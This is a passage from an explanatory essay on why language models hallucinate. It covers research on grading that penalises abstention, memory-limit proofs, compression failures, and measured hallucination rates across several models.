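The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of answers and a calculator that responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would be a poor model of how people write. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point, that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

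Post-training could teach models to do this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average. They suggest stating a confidence level t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 75% the deduction is 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

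### Deriving hallucination from limited memory

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) assume that training covers every fact and that every other claim counts as false. They also assume that the facts follow no pattern and are rare among plausible claims. The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, and log loss measures the errors.

When memory is limited, they prove, the best strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence, to give that same confidence to some fraction q of the false claims, and to give the rest zero. This takes

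log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

With five bits per birthday, for example, about 11 of the 364 wrong dates would look exactly as good as the right one.

Storing some facts exactly and rejecting everything else takes much more memory per fact than recognising all of them and accepting a few false ones. Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Storing one of these exactly takes nearly 60 bits. With a memory of 10 bits per string, a model could store only about a sixth of them exactly, or it could recognise all of them and wrongly accept one in 1,024 other strings. The transformers gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, and used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. Fine-tuning a larger pretrained model on the identification numbers of real books gave similar results.

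Because the false claims have the same confidence as the facts, a stricter threshold can't remove them afterwards. A model that learned to be cautious from the start could do better. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, show that if a model has R bits per fact and accepts a share α of the facts, it must accept at least

2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

of the false claims. With five bits per fact, accepting every fact means accepting at least one false claim in 32. Accepting only half of the facts lowers this minimum to one in 4,096. Caution greatly reduces false answers, but log loss alone would not lead a model to adopt it.

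Xu and colleagues also consider worlds in which some facts follow from rules. Rules and isolated facts compete for the same memory, so a model can learn the rules and handle new cases well but still make up isolated facts. In their experiments, training on more facts that followed from rules did not always help a model tell true isolated facts from false ones. Rules and isolated facts competed less in larger models.

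Chlon, Karim and Awada (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, connect hallucination with compression differently. They study yes-or-no judgements that a model has to base on documents in its prompt. Reordering the documents should not change the answer, but it often does. Training keeps code length short on average over many orders, but the model can still predict badly for a particular one.

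Chlon and colleagues propose estimating how much information the documents provide and letting the model answer only if that is enough. Raising the probability of an answer from 1% to 95% takes at least 6 bits, while raising it from 50% to 95% takes only 0.7. In a test on 528 new items, the hallucination rate was at most 0.7%, and the model declined to answer between 21% and 28% of the time, both with 95% confidence. The method needs an outside standard of correctness, such as a database or a reliable checker. Chlon and colleagues call these errors compression failures, but the model lacks evidence in the prompt, not detail lost from its weights, so their results do not support Chiang's explanation.

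Limited memory makes errors more likely, but whichever kind of information a model lacks, it can answer "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. To do this reliably, it needs a way to distinguish what it has stored from what it hasn't, which itself takes memory, and training that rewards "I don't know" over a guess.

### How often current models make things up

Recent measurements suggest that this choice matters a lot. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of microbes and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. The models classified the nonexistent species anyway in 33.6% of responses. The rate was 92% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for GPT-5 nano, which did slightly better than the full GPT-5. Since GPT-5 nano is smaller than GPT-5, storage capacity can't explain that difference.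 But the test doesn't measure whether models answer when they do know the species, so a model that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the penalty for errors in the prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

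Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so it would have looked worse in a ranking by accuracy. When the penalties were stated, the remedy improved the scores.

On AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It gives GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. These figures are second-hand, and all three companies have since released newer models.

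### Two readings of the loss

On one reading of Chiang's metaphor, loss is evidence against understanding. A model that keeps the surface features of a subject but loses its underlying principles can only imitate it, as GPT-3 did when it produced five-digit answers without carrying. GPT-3's failure on new sums would be equally strong evidence against understanding even if the model could recite every arithmetic textbook word for word.

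On the other reading, any understanding requires some loss. The formula for falling bodies ignores air resistance, and the law of supply and demand doesn't give the size of a price change. Someone who remembered every fall and every price would lose no information, but might have no principle to apply to a new case.

We can't determine which reading fits a particular model from the number of bits lost. We have to look at which questions the model can no longer answer, and at what it does when asked one. A historian who has forgotten a general's birthday understands the war as well as before. If she confidently gives a false date, she may still understand the war, but she is mistaken about how much she knows.
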